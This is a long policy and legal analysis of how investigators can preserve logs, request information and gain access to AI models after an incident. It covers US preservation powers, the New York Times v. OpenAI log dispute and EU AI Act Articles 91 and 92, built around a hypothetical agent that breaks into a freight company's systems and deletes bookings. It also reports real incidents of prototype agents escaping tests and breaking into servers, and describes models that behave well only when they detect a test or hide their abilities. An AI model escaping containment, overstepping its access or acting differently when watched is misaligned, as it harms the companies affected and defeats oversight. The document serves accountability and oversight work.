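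California's SB 53 also sets no minimum period for keeping logs or weights, though it requires a frontier developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted text for five years. Some proposals would fill this gap by requiring a recorder similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.

### Powers that freeze data afterwards

The quickest American tool is a preservation letter under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f). A federal, state or local authority can use one to make a provider of communications or remote computing services preserve records while the authority seeks a warrant or other legal process. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and the authority can renew the request for another 90. The letter doesn't need a judge's approval, so an official who knows where to address it can send it within the hour.

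The letter preserves only records that exist when it arrives, so it doesn't cover logs created later. It also applies only to certain kinds of provider. A cloud provider plainly qualifies. An AI developer that runs a public chatbot arguably does too, but it could claim that it isn't acting as that kind of provider when it tests an unreleased model on its own cluster. The section sets no specific penalty for a company that ignores the letter.

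A company can also have a duty to keep evidence without receiving a letter. In US civil litigation, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must suspend routine deletion of relevant records, including logs (a litigation hold). If it loses electronic data that it should have kept, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the judge finds that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the data, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

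A court can also order preservation directly. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, which is much faster than ruling on an ordinary motion. The order can last up to 14 days unless extended.

The European Commission has an explicit retention power under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It used this power after users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated undressed images of women and children. X had to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reported that the Commission announced the order on Thursday, 8 January 2026, three days after condemning the images.

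The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* noted that the Commission hadn't yet opened an investigation when it issued the order. It opened one 18 days later, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). But the Grok order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms, which Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* dates to January 2025.

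The DSA's retention power applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covered Grok through X, but wouldn't cover a research cluster running an unreleased model. Article 89 of the AI Act lets the AI Office take "necessary actions" to monitor model providers but, unlike the DSA, doesn't mention retention. The AI Office could still ask a developer to keep its logs, and most developers would probably agree, but one that refused could argue that Article 89 doesn't require it to keep them. In criminal cases, EU authorities can also send preservation orders directly to service providers in other member states.

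### New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-documented attempt to stop an AI developer from deleting its logs was made in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, its stored conversations with users, to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI kept deleting some of those conversations, mostly because users had asked it to.

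| Date | Step | Days since the lawsuit began |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2023 | The New York Times sues | 0 |
| 23 January 2024 | It writes to OpenAI demanding preservation | 27 |
| 13 January 2025 | The news organisations ask the court for an order | 383 |
| 13 May 2025 | The court orders preservation | 503 |
| 26 June 2025 | A second judge upholds the order | 547 |
| 26 September 2025 | The duty to preserve new data ends | 639 |
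| 15 December 2025 | OpenAI delivers 20 million conversations, heavily redacted | 719 |
| 22 January 2026 | It delivers a version with fewer redactions | 757 |

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this voluntarily. Wang then directed it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested or a privacy law required the deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The preservation request had been before the court for 120 days, so logs kept for only 30 days could have expired before the order.

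The order covered ChatGPT's consumer and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI had never stored.

OpenAI (2025) objected in June that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people and would take months of engineering work. It also argued that the order was speculative because nobody had shown that deleted chats were more likely than others to contain newspaper articles. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. The inference would be stronger after a cyberattack, because someone who used an agent to break into a company would have an obvious motive to delete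 the conversation.

The parties fought separately over access to the logs. The news organisations first requested them in May and June 2024. They later proposed a sample of 120 million conversations, but accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search the sample for relevant conversations itself instead of handing it all over. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

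By then OpenAI had delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. A more readable version arrived about 20 months after the first request and a week before the evidence-gathering deadline. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say in their motion for sanctions that throughout this dispute OpenAI had another 78 million conversations with personal details already removed. They learned the full story only when an OpenAI witness testified for a second time, in April 2026.

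The News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI took no steps to carry out the preservation order, and that more than a million conversations chosen for the sample were lost as a result. OpenAI accuses them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). If the allegation is true, an investigator can't assume that a preservation order stops deletion, and somebody has to check that engineers have switched it off.

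A regulator investigating a dangerous model would still have to find out what records the company had and in what form, even though it would surely get a faster hearing than newspapers in a copyright case and might need a few thousand transcripts instead of 20 million. News Plaintiffs describe OpenAI storing its logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. If other developers do the same, even logs that survive may take much longer to search after the first month.

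### The conflict with data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and, in many cases, to erase it on request. There are exceptions for legal claims and legal obligations, but the obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so a New York judge's order doesn't count as one. OpenAI (2025) told Wang the day after her order that it would have to disregard legal and contractual commitments to its users. A Commission retention order is made under EU law, so X had much stronger grounds for refusing requests to erase data about Grok.

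The usual reply to the privacy objection is to limit the freeze in scope, access and time, and the OpenAI case eventually had all three limits. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) describes the settlement that the court approved in October 2025. OpenAI stopped setting aside new data, except from certain listed accounts, and the settlement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI kept the rest in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The broad freeze had lasted 136 days.

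Sealed storage only partly answers the objection. Conversations that people thought they had deleted are still attractive to thieves, and the risk of theft grows the longer they are kept.

In the freight case, though, a freeze would do little harm to privacy, because the investigator needs only a few nights of transcripts from one research cluster, and these probably contain little about members of the public. The harm would be greater if nobody knew which model was responsible, because the first freeze would then have to be wide. Maatman and colleagues expect courts to accept a broad freeze at first and negotiate its scope later. For example, an investigator could freeze a whole week's logs for three days and release most of them once it was clear which systems mattered.

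### The demand in the first hour

A preservation demand has to be specific enough for an engineer to act on that night. In the freight case, a good one would list:

- the period, in a stated time zone, starting well before the Tuesday login and running until further notice;
- the freight company's addresses, the stolen account, and any known model names, clusters and user accounts;
- agent transcripts, monitoring alerts and system access logs;
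- every checkpoint that could have been running, plus the software and settings needed to run it again;
- compute records;
- staff messages about the incident, including those in chat channels that delete automatically;
- existing copies, extracts and backups of any of this.

The demand should also tell the company to suspend deletion, compression and overwriting, name the engineer who did so, and state which records it has already lost and which are due to expire next. The investigator should send separate demands to the cloud provider and to any customer that stores its own logs. If the legal power covers only existing records, as 2703(f) does, the investigator will have to send another demand for later records or get a court order.

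Finally, the demand should ask for a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whether the file is a one-line log or two terabytes of weights. Changing a single character of the log or a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

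The company calculates the hashes on Friday night and sends them to the investigator at once. When the company hands over the files three months later, the investigator runs the same program and compares the results. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since Friday. The investigator must receive the hashes immediately, because a company that held the only copy could alter a file and replace its hash.

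A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can hash two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes, and several machines can share the work. The company has little reason to object, because the hash of a large file reveals practically nothing about its contents. US federal courts accept hashes as a way to authenticate copied data under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

Redaction complicates the check, because removing one name from a transcript changes its hash. The company should therefore keep the sealed original. It should also hash each transcript separately, so that an investigator can verify one without opening the rest.

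A hash can't show that a file was genuine when the developer hashed it. If someone at the developer edited a transcript on Wednesday, a hash made on Friday will match the edited version. To detect the edit, the investigator would have to compare the transcript with records outside the developer's control, such as the freight company's access log or a backup the cloud provider made on Tuesday night.

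## Requesting documents and answers under the EU AI Act

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and answers from the developer of a general-purpose model, whereas a demand to keep records doesn't let investigators read them. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows it to send a request without first opening formal proceedings, so officials can send one as soon as they have written it.

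### What the Commission may ask, and whom

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask for the documentation a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, plus "any additional information" needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it built and tested the model. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report incidents.

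Agent transcripts and access logs aren't part of that standard paperwork, so an investigator would have to request them as "additional information". That term is broad enough to include them, but the request must serve to check compliance. In the freight case, the AI Office could request Tuesday night's transcripts to check whether the developer had assessed the risk of its agents breaking into other companies' systems, but not simply to find out who deleted the bookings. The connection to compliance is easy to show for a model with systemic risk. Article 55 doesn't apply to a less capable model, and its developer could reasonably ask what a break-in has to do with its duties under Article 53.

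Article 91 covers only the provider of the model, so the AI Office can't use it to get compute records from a cloud company or test records from an outside evaluator.

Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The office could skip this in an emergency, but a one-hour call might be worthwhile, because officials can ask for the right logs if they know which ones exist and how the company stores them. The newspapers suing OpenAI lacked this information for many months.

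The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the period for replying, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must reply. If the provider is a company, the reply must come from someone with legal authority to represent it, so an engineer without that authority can't answer for the company by emailing a test transcript. Lawyers may reply for the company, but it remains fully responsible for any errors in their answers.

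The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information. It has to give reasons and show that the information is necessary and proportionate for its own work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a rapporteur makes the request with the approval of at least a third of the members (20 in a panel of 60). The Commission could still refuse. The experts can use this process to press a reluctant Commission, but it's unlikely to be faster than officials acting on their own.

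### How short the deadline can be

Article 91 lets the Commission choose the deadline for a reply and sets no minimum or maximum, so the article would allow a deadline of one day. The implementing regulation directs the Commission to consider both the provider's right to be heard and the need for a quick investigation. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission must then consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. The same regulation guarantees companies at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings against them, but it sets no similar minimum for information requests.

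The rule for counting time is a bigger obstacle. Time periods under the Act start on the next working day after the event that triggers them. If the AI Office sent a one-day request at 6 p.m. on Friday, the developer would have until the end of Monday to reply, 78 hours later. A one-day request sent at 9 a.m. on Tuesday would expire at the end of Wednesday, 39 hours later. On a literal reading, then, the Commission can't compel an answer on the day it asks for one. It can still request a same-day answer, and a company that wants to look cooperative may well give one.

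The rules on delivery could cause further delay. Companies must send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, a certified type that identifies the signer. The Commission treats a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement. A file counts as not received if it is unusable or contains "viruses, malware or other threats". This rule makes sense for ordinary paperwork, but the logs of a cyberattack may well contain the attack code. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it. Officials who expect such files would do better to agree on a safe way to transfer them before the deadline.

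The regulation also provides for companies to share information in real time or near real time, through an API or something similar. The Commission decides how and for how long. A live feed of monitoring alerts would be the best way to check the developer's claim that the activity has stopped. It's unclear whether Article 91 alone could require one, since it describes supplying specified information within a set period.

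### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU. On 26 August, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission called the requests a preliminary step before possible investigations and didn't name the companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

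The questions concerned how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Soares reported that the Commission also pressed companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

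The Commission doesn't seem to have published the reply deadlines. It hasn't published any answers either, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 30 companies replied on time or how useful the replies were.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a technical term in EU competition law and the Digital Services Act. Under both, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for failing to answer. To fine a company for not answering, it has to ask again by a formal decision. The Commission took both steps with Microsoft over the AI features of its search engine Bing. It first asked about them on 14 March 2024, then sent a legally binding request on 17 May with a deadline of 27 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). The deadline was 74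 days after the first request.

The AI Act doesn't divide requests in this way. Article 91 mentions only a "request", and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with one, even one titled a "simple" request. The provider might object that the title was misleading, or that Article 91 requires the request to mention fines only for bad answers, not for failing to answer. Neither objection looks strong, because the power to fine comes from the Act, not the request's title. The AI Office could still avoid the argument by dropping the word "simple".

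### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials said at a briefing that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them (Foo, 2026). The Commission had no power to compel answers until 2 August. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally" (Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

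Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since OpenAI's public disclosure | Days since Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion | 0 | – |
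| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three break-ins | 9 | 0 |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers take effect | 12 | 3 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends general requests to more than 30 providers | 34 | 25 |
| 9 October | News media report that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic | 80 | 71 |
| 4 December | The Commission is still assessing their replies | 136 | 127 |

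Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives the October date. The news came from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Virkkunen may have been referring partly to the August requests, so it is unclear when the AI Office first asked about the incidents. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates those questions to October. If so, they came at least 72 days after OpenAI's disclosure and at least 63 days after Anthropic's.

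The law accounts for only the first 12 of OpenAI's 72 days and the first three of Anthropic's 63. From 2 August the Commission could have sent each company questions the same afternoon. It chose to see what the companies would volunteer, which is reasonable when a company is cooperative and the incident has ended, but would be a poor way to handle an incident that was still going on.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company can answer all of these sensible questions with a memo, and it can choose which logs to search, just as the developer did before its Friday statement in the freight case. In an open letter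 described in the same newsletter, the signatories say that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

By 4 December, both companies had replied and the Commission was assessing what they had sent. The people Stanciuc cites said formal investigations could open that month or in January.

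### Can the AI Office ask about a model that isn't on the market?

A developer whose unreleased prototype breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did, could tell the AI Office that the Act doesn't apply. The Act's text gives some support to that claim and some to the opposite view.

The Commission's view is that a provider's duties begin with the large pre-training run. The best support for this is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The Act's introductory recitals likewise call for measures throughout a model's life. A duty that began only at release would also be of little use against the risk of a model escaping from a test, since such a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

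Article 2(8) supports the critics because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. On a question-and-answer page, the European Commission describes a provider as someone who develops a model "and places it on the market". Under Recital 97, providers' obligations should apply once their models are on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests.

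An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower position than the Commission's public one. The official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is easy to understand, but the text of the Act gives it little support. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into someone's server hasn't been supplied to anyone. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that would help the Commission only if an accidental escape counted as such testing. An escape doesn't fit well with the Act's definition, which is a trial of a system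 for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data.

The Commission has a better argument when the developer already sells a related model in the EU. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a prototype built on a released model would be part of a product already on the market. The people Stanciuc cites also suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, in which case the breach would be in how the company prepared for the test. If a developer had trained its prototype from scratch and sold nothing in Europe, the critics would probably win.

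No court has settled this question, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose to reply. Until a court rules, an official who needs an answer quickly could write the request about the model the company sells and ask for the test transcripts as evidence of how well it manages that model's risks. The company might object, but it would have to explain why its conduct in testing is irrelevant to a closely related product.

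### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly wider count of 40 people working on AI safety. The EU's cybersecurity agency and a cybersecurity unit within the Commission also help. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

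A small unit can send an urgent request, which one lawyer and one engineer could draft in an afternoon, but reading the reply is harder. Suppose a developer handed over about 141,000 transcripts, as many as Anthropic had to check in its first review in July. If all 36 people read for eight hours a day and spent ten minutes on each transcript, they would read 1,728 a day and need 82 working days to finish. Software would cut this time enormously, but only if the unit had it ready and the files arrived in a format the software could read.

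The unit can't put everyone on one case. In August it sent requests to more than 30 companies, nearly one for each member of staff, and it now has to assess the replies. Two serious incidents in the same week would probably force it to choose between them. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to have anyone on duty at night or at weekends. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but must get the resources and expertise "to act immediately".

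A narrow request would help, because one person reading at the same speed could finish forty transcripts from one night in less than a day. Officials could ask for more once they knew what to look for.

### Powers over finished AI systems

Article 91 concerns models, whereas an AI system also includes the software around the model, such as the chat window, filters, standing instructions and connected tools. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gives part of this work to the AI Office.

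As Christoph described the proposal in May 2026, the office would have exclusive authority over an AI system when the same company develops both the system and the model inside it. It would also supervise AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT fits the first description, and Grok, as part of X, seems to fit both.

This could save time when nobody knows whether the model or the surrounding software caused an incident. If ChatGPT were involved, one authority could investigate both. But if a hospital's triage software ran on another company's model, the national authority would still oversee the software and the AI Office would oversee the model, and each might have to wait for the other's findings. The new powers probably wouldn't help much in the freight case, since a test on a research cluster isn't a product on the market either.

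The Commission's July regulation sets the procedure only for models. Articles 75c and 75d of the amended Act require a separate procedure for AI systems, which was still in draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* appeared on 19 November 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, broadly supports the draft's rules on access to the Commission's file. It wants equal treatment on time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. A customer or outside tester may hold the only copy of a log, and will be slower to volunteer it if the company under investigation might read it.

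## Getting access to the model itself under the EU AI Act

When the Commission requests information, the company chooses which logs to search and how to describe the results. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission examine the model itself. Commission officials or appointed experts can query the model, inspect its weights and use the same systems as the company's engineers. The Commission can do this without getting a court's permission or opening a formal investigation.

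### Two grounds for an evaluation

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an official online text of the Act, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each of the 27 member states. The office doesn't need the Board's approval, and the article sets no minimum time for the consultation. A morning email asking for comments by 5 p.m. might be enough, though a company could later object that 27 governments can't form a considered view in a day. Skipping the consultation would be riskier, because a court can annul an EU decision for omitting such a step.

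The AI Office also needs one of two grounds for the evaluation. Either the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, or the office is investigating systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk.

The systemic-risk ground is about two days faster than the insufficient-information ground because the Commission can go straight to an access decision. To rely on insufficient information, it must first request information under Article 91 and find the answers inadequate. Documents that a company volunteers don't obviously count, since they weren't supplied under that article. The systemic-risk provision mentions a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel, as a typical reason to start, but the words "in particular" show that the AI Office can also start without one.

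The table assumes that the AI Office begins work at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, that every deadline is one day, and that the Board responds within hours.

| | Insufficient information | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any general-purpose model | Only models with systemic risk |
| Information request first? | Yes | No |
| Access decision | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Deadline for access | End of Friday, 87 hours after the start | End of Wednesday, 39 hours after the start |

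In the freight case, a model that breaks into companies without being told to could be a systemic risk because it might do the same elsewhere, though the loss of one company's bookings is not one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office would have to explain why it suspected the model and not the contractor, and the anonymous post alone is weak support. The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models would also arise here.

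Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may choose to hold a dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. Even a short call could prevent a mistake, because officials who don't know what the company calls the model, or that it has saved several checkpoints, could easily order access to the wrong version.

Article 92 assigns the evaluation to the AI Office and the request for access to the Commission. This split has no legal effect because the Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* explains.

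### A possible hearing of ten working days

A company's best argument for delaying access is in Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*. It gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 18, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must give a company at least ten working days, normally two weeks, to comment before taking a "measure, decision or order".

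It is unclear whether the hearing requirement applies to access decisions. The wording is broad, and the Commission's own regulation calls a demand for access a decision. But Article 94 applies Article 18 only with the necessary changes, and a hearing makes most sense for orders that restrict a product or withdraw it from sale. An access decision gathers evidence. EU competition officials can inspect a company's offices without warning, because two weeks' notice would give the company time to remove evidence. The Commission probably has the stronger case that it can demand access without a hearing, though no court has decided the question.

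In an emergency, the Commission may be able to act before hearing the company. Article 18 allows this when urgency makes a prior hearing impossible, but the authority must then hear the company as soon as it can and promptly review the decision. An agent still moving through hospital networks would surely qualify as urgent. The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case because it had ended before OpenAI noticed it. The Commission could argue that the case was urgent because logs were due for deletion within the month, but the company might answer that a promise to preserve them would remove the urgency.

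### When the deadline can fall

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the details of access. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers. It sets no minimum period for providing access. Each decision sets its own time limit, and the provider must give access both within that limit and "without undue delay". A company that could create an account in ten minutes arguably breaks this rule by waiting until the final hour, although officials would struggle to prove that it could have moved faster.

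As with information requests, the period starts on the next working day, so a decision sent at 9 a.m. on Tuesday has the same deadline as one sent at 6 p.m. that day. The AI Office can therefore spend the day consulting the Board without delaying the deadline.

The Commission could save more time by setting the limit in hours. The regulation adopts the EU's general rules on time periods, which cover periods expressed in hours. On a literal reading, a four-hour limit in a decision sent on Tuesday would begin at midnight and expire at 4 a.m. on Wednesday in Brussels, when it is 7 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco. That is 19 hours after the AI Office started work, and 20 hours sooner than a one-day limit would expire. If the decision were sent on a Friday, the four-hour limit would not expire until 4 a.m. on Monday.

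A company can request an extension, but the regulation doesn't suspend the deadline while the Commission considers the request. The Commission would find some reasons hard to dismiss, for example that the company had shut the model down after the incident and given its chips to another project.

The 21-day minimum for replies to preliminary findings doesn't delay access. The draft regulation allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

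### What the Commission can demand

Article 2 of the regulation lists what an access decision may cover:

- an API, or the internal access that the company's staff use;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system state, which evaluators can inspect and modify while they interact with the model.

The system state includes the intermediate numbers a model computes as it works through a prompt. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to an idea, such as "this is a test", and suppress that pattern. If a model behaves well only while the pattern is active, its good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

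Access can extend to everything the provider's employees can reach, and the provider must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. In an investigation of a cyberattack, for example, the provider would have to remove a filter that blocks every question about hacking.

The Act itself mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company could argue that weights and servers go beyond this, but that argument looks weak because the phrase is open-ended. A better argument would rely on the regulation's requirement that access be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. For example, officials may not need a model's weights to find out whether it will delete a customer's bookings.

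Logs of past use aren't on the list. Employee-level access would normally include them and would let evaluators search the transcripts themselves instead of relying on the company's search. The company could object that Article 92 covers evaluating a model, not searching old transcripts. An official who needs the transcripts quickly could avoid the dispute by sending an Article 91 request for them on the same day as the access decision.

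The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, including speed and the number of requests the system must handle. These matter because a model's outputs vary randomly from run to run. Suppose the model in the freight case deletes the bookings in one run out of every 100. Evaluators would have only about a 40% chance of seeing this in 50 runs, and would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. If each run takes half an hour, 300 runs take 150 hours one after another, but an hour and a half if the company allows 100 at a time.

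The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record its access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A company that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they suspected and could adjust the model before they finished. Switching off logging should be quick for ordinary API access, since OpenAI and Anthropic already offer zero data retention. It is harder for internal systems, because the same logs may be used to monitor the model for misbehavior.

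Switching off the company's logs also removes an independent record of what the evaluators did. The company couldn't show that they had altered a file by mistake, and the Commission couldn't use the company's records to rebut such a claim. The Commission would be wise to keep complete logs of its own.

### Remote queries, the company's systems or a copy

"Access to model weights" could mean working with the weights on the developer's computers or keeping a copy on the Commission's. The regulation leaves this choice to the access decision, and it considerably affects what an evaluator can test.

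| Form of access | What evaluators can test | What they must take on trust | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | How the model responds to chosen inputs, including those from the incident | That the company has connected the right version | Rebuilding the tools and surroundings the model had |
| The company's own systems | Weights, checkpoints, code and internal state in the original software, and what is running now | That the company's tools show everything | Credentials, security checks and staff to act as guides |
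| A copy of the weights | Almost anything, including retraining, out of the company's sight | That the copy is the model from the incident | Hardware, software and secure storage |

Remote queries are the easiest to arrange. In the freight case, evaluators could give the model the start of Tuesday's transcript, connect it to a simulated booking system and see what it did. If it deleted the bookings unprompted in several runs, the contractor explanation would look much weaker. If it didn't, the evaluators couldn't tell from its answers alone whether the company had connected a newer version, by mistake or deliberately.

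Access to the company's own systems deals with that problem. Evaluators can hash the weights on the server and compare the result with the hash the company sent on the first night. They can run the checkpoint in the same software it used on Tuesday. They can also list the jobs on the research cluster, so this is the only one of the three kinds of access that directly addresses whether the model is still running. Evaluators may not have to travel, since many engineers work remotely, but a developer that keeps its most sensitive systems on isolated machines might insist that they come in person. Article 92 doesn't let officials force their way into a building, so they can enter only if the company lets them in.

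A copy of the model gives evaluators the most independence. They can retrain it to bring out abilities that it normally hides or refuses to use, and can spend months doing so. But a copy also gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from. Developers would certainly object to this, with some justification, because a thief would only need to break into the less secure location. A copy also can't show evaluators what is happening on the developer's own computing clusters.

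None of these forms reveals why the company thought its test was safe to run. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety work also consists of decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that providers don't have to disclose them as decisions. Evaluators could find a hole in a test environment without learning that an engineer had warned about it in June. They would need staff messages to learn about the warning.

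### Two terabytes in 27 minutes

If the Commission does want a copy, the transfer is quick. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a speed that data centres easily reach, the transfer takes just under 27 minutes.

| Connection speed | Time to transfer two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 hours 27 minutes |
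| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout, which it rarely does over a long distance. Five checkpoints would take five times as long, about two and a quarter hours at 10 gigabits per second. The slowest row is more realistic than it looks, because a developer may restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need days to copy them. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. Someone with authority would have to lift the restriction for the Commission, and a careful company would first want to confirm that the request really came from the Commission.

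Running the model after the transfer takes more preparation. The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so two terabytes of weights need at least 15 of them. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so two servers would hold the weights and leave about 250 gigabytes for the model's working memory, enough for a modest number of runs at once. Evaluators could halve the size by storing each weight in one byte, but this changes the model slightly, and the company would say that any bad behaviour came from the change.

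Renting two such servers might take as little as a few minutes, but finding a secure enough place is harder. A commercial cloud would put a developer's most valuable asset on another company's computers, quite possibly a competitor's, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own models. A publicly owned supercomputer avoids that problem, but somebody would have to interrupt the work of the people already using it.

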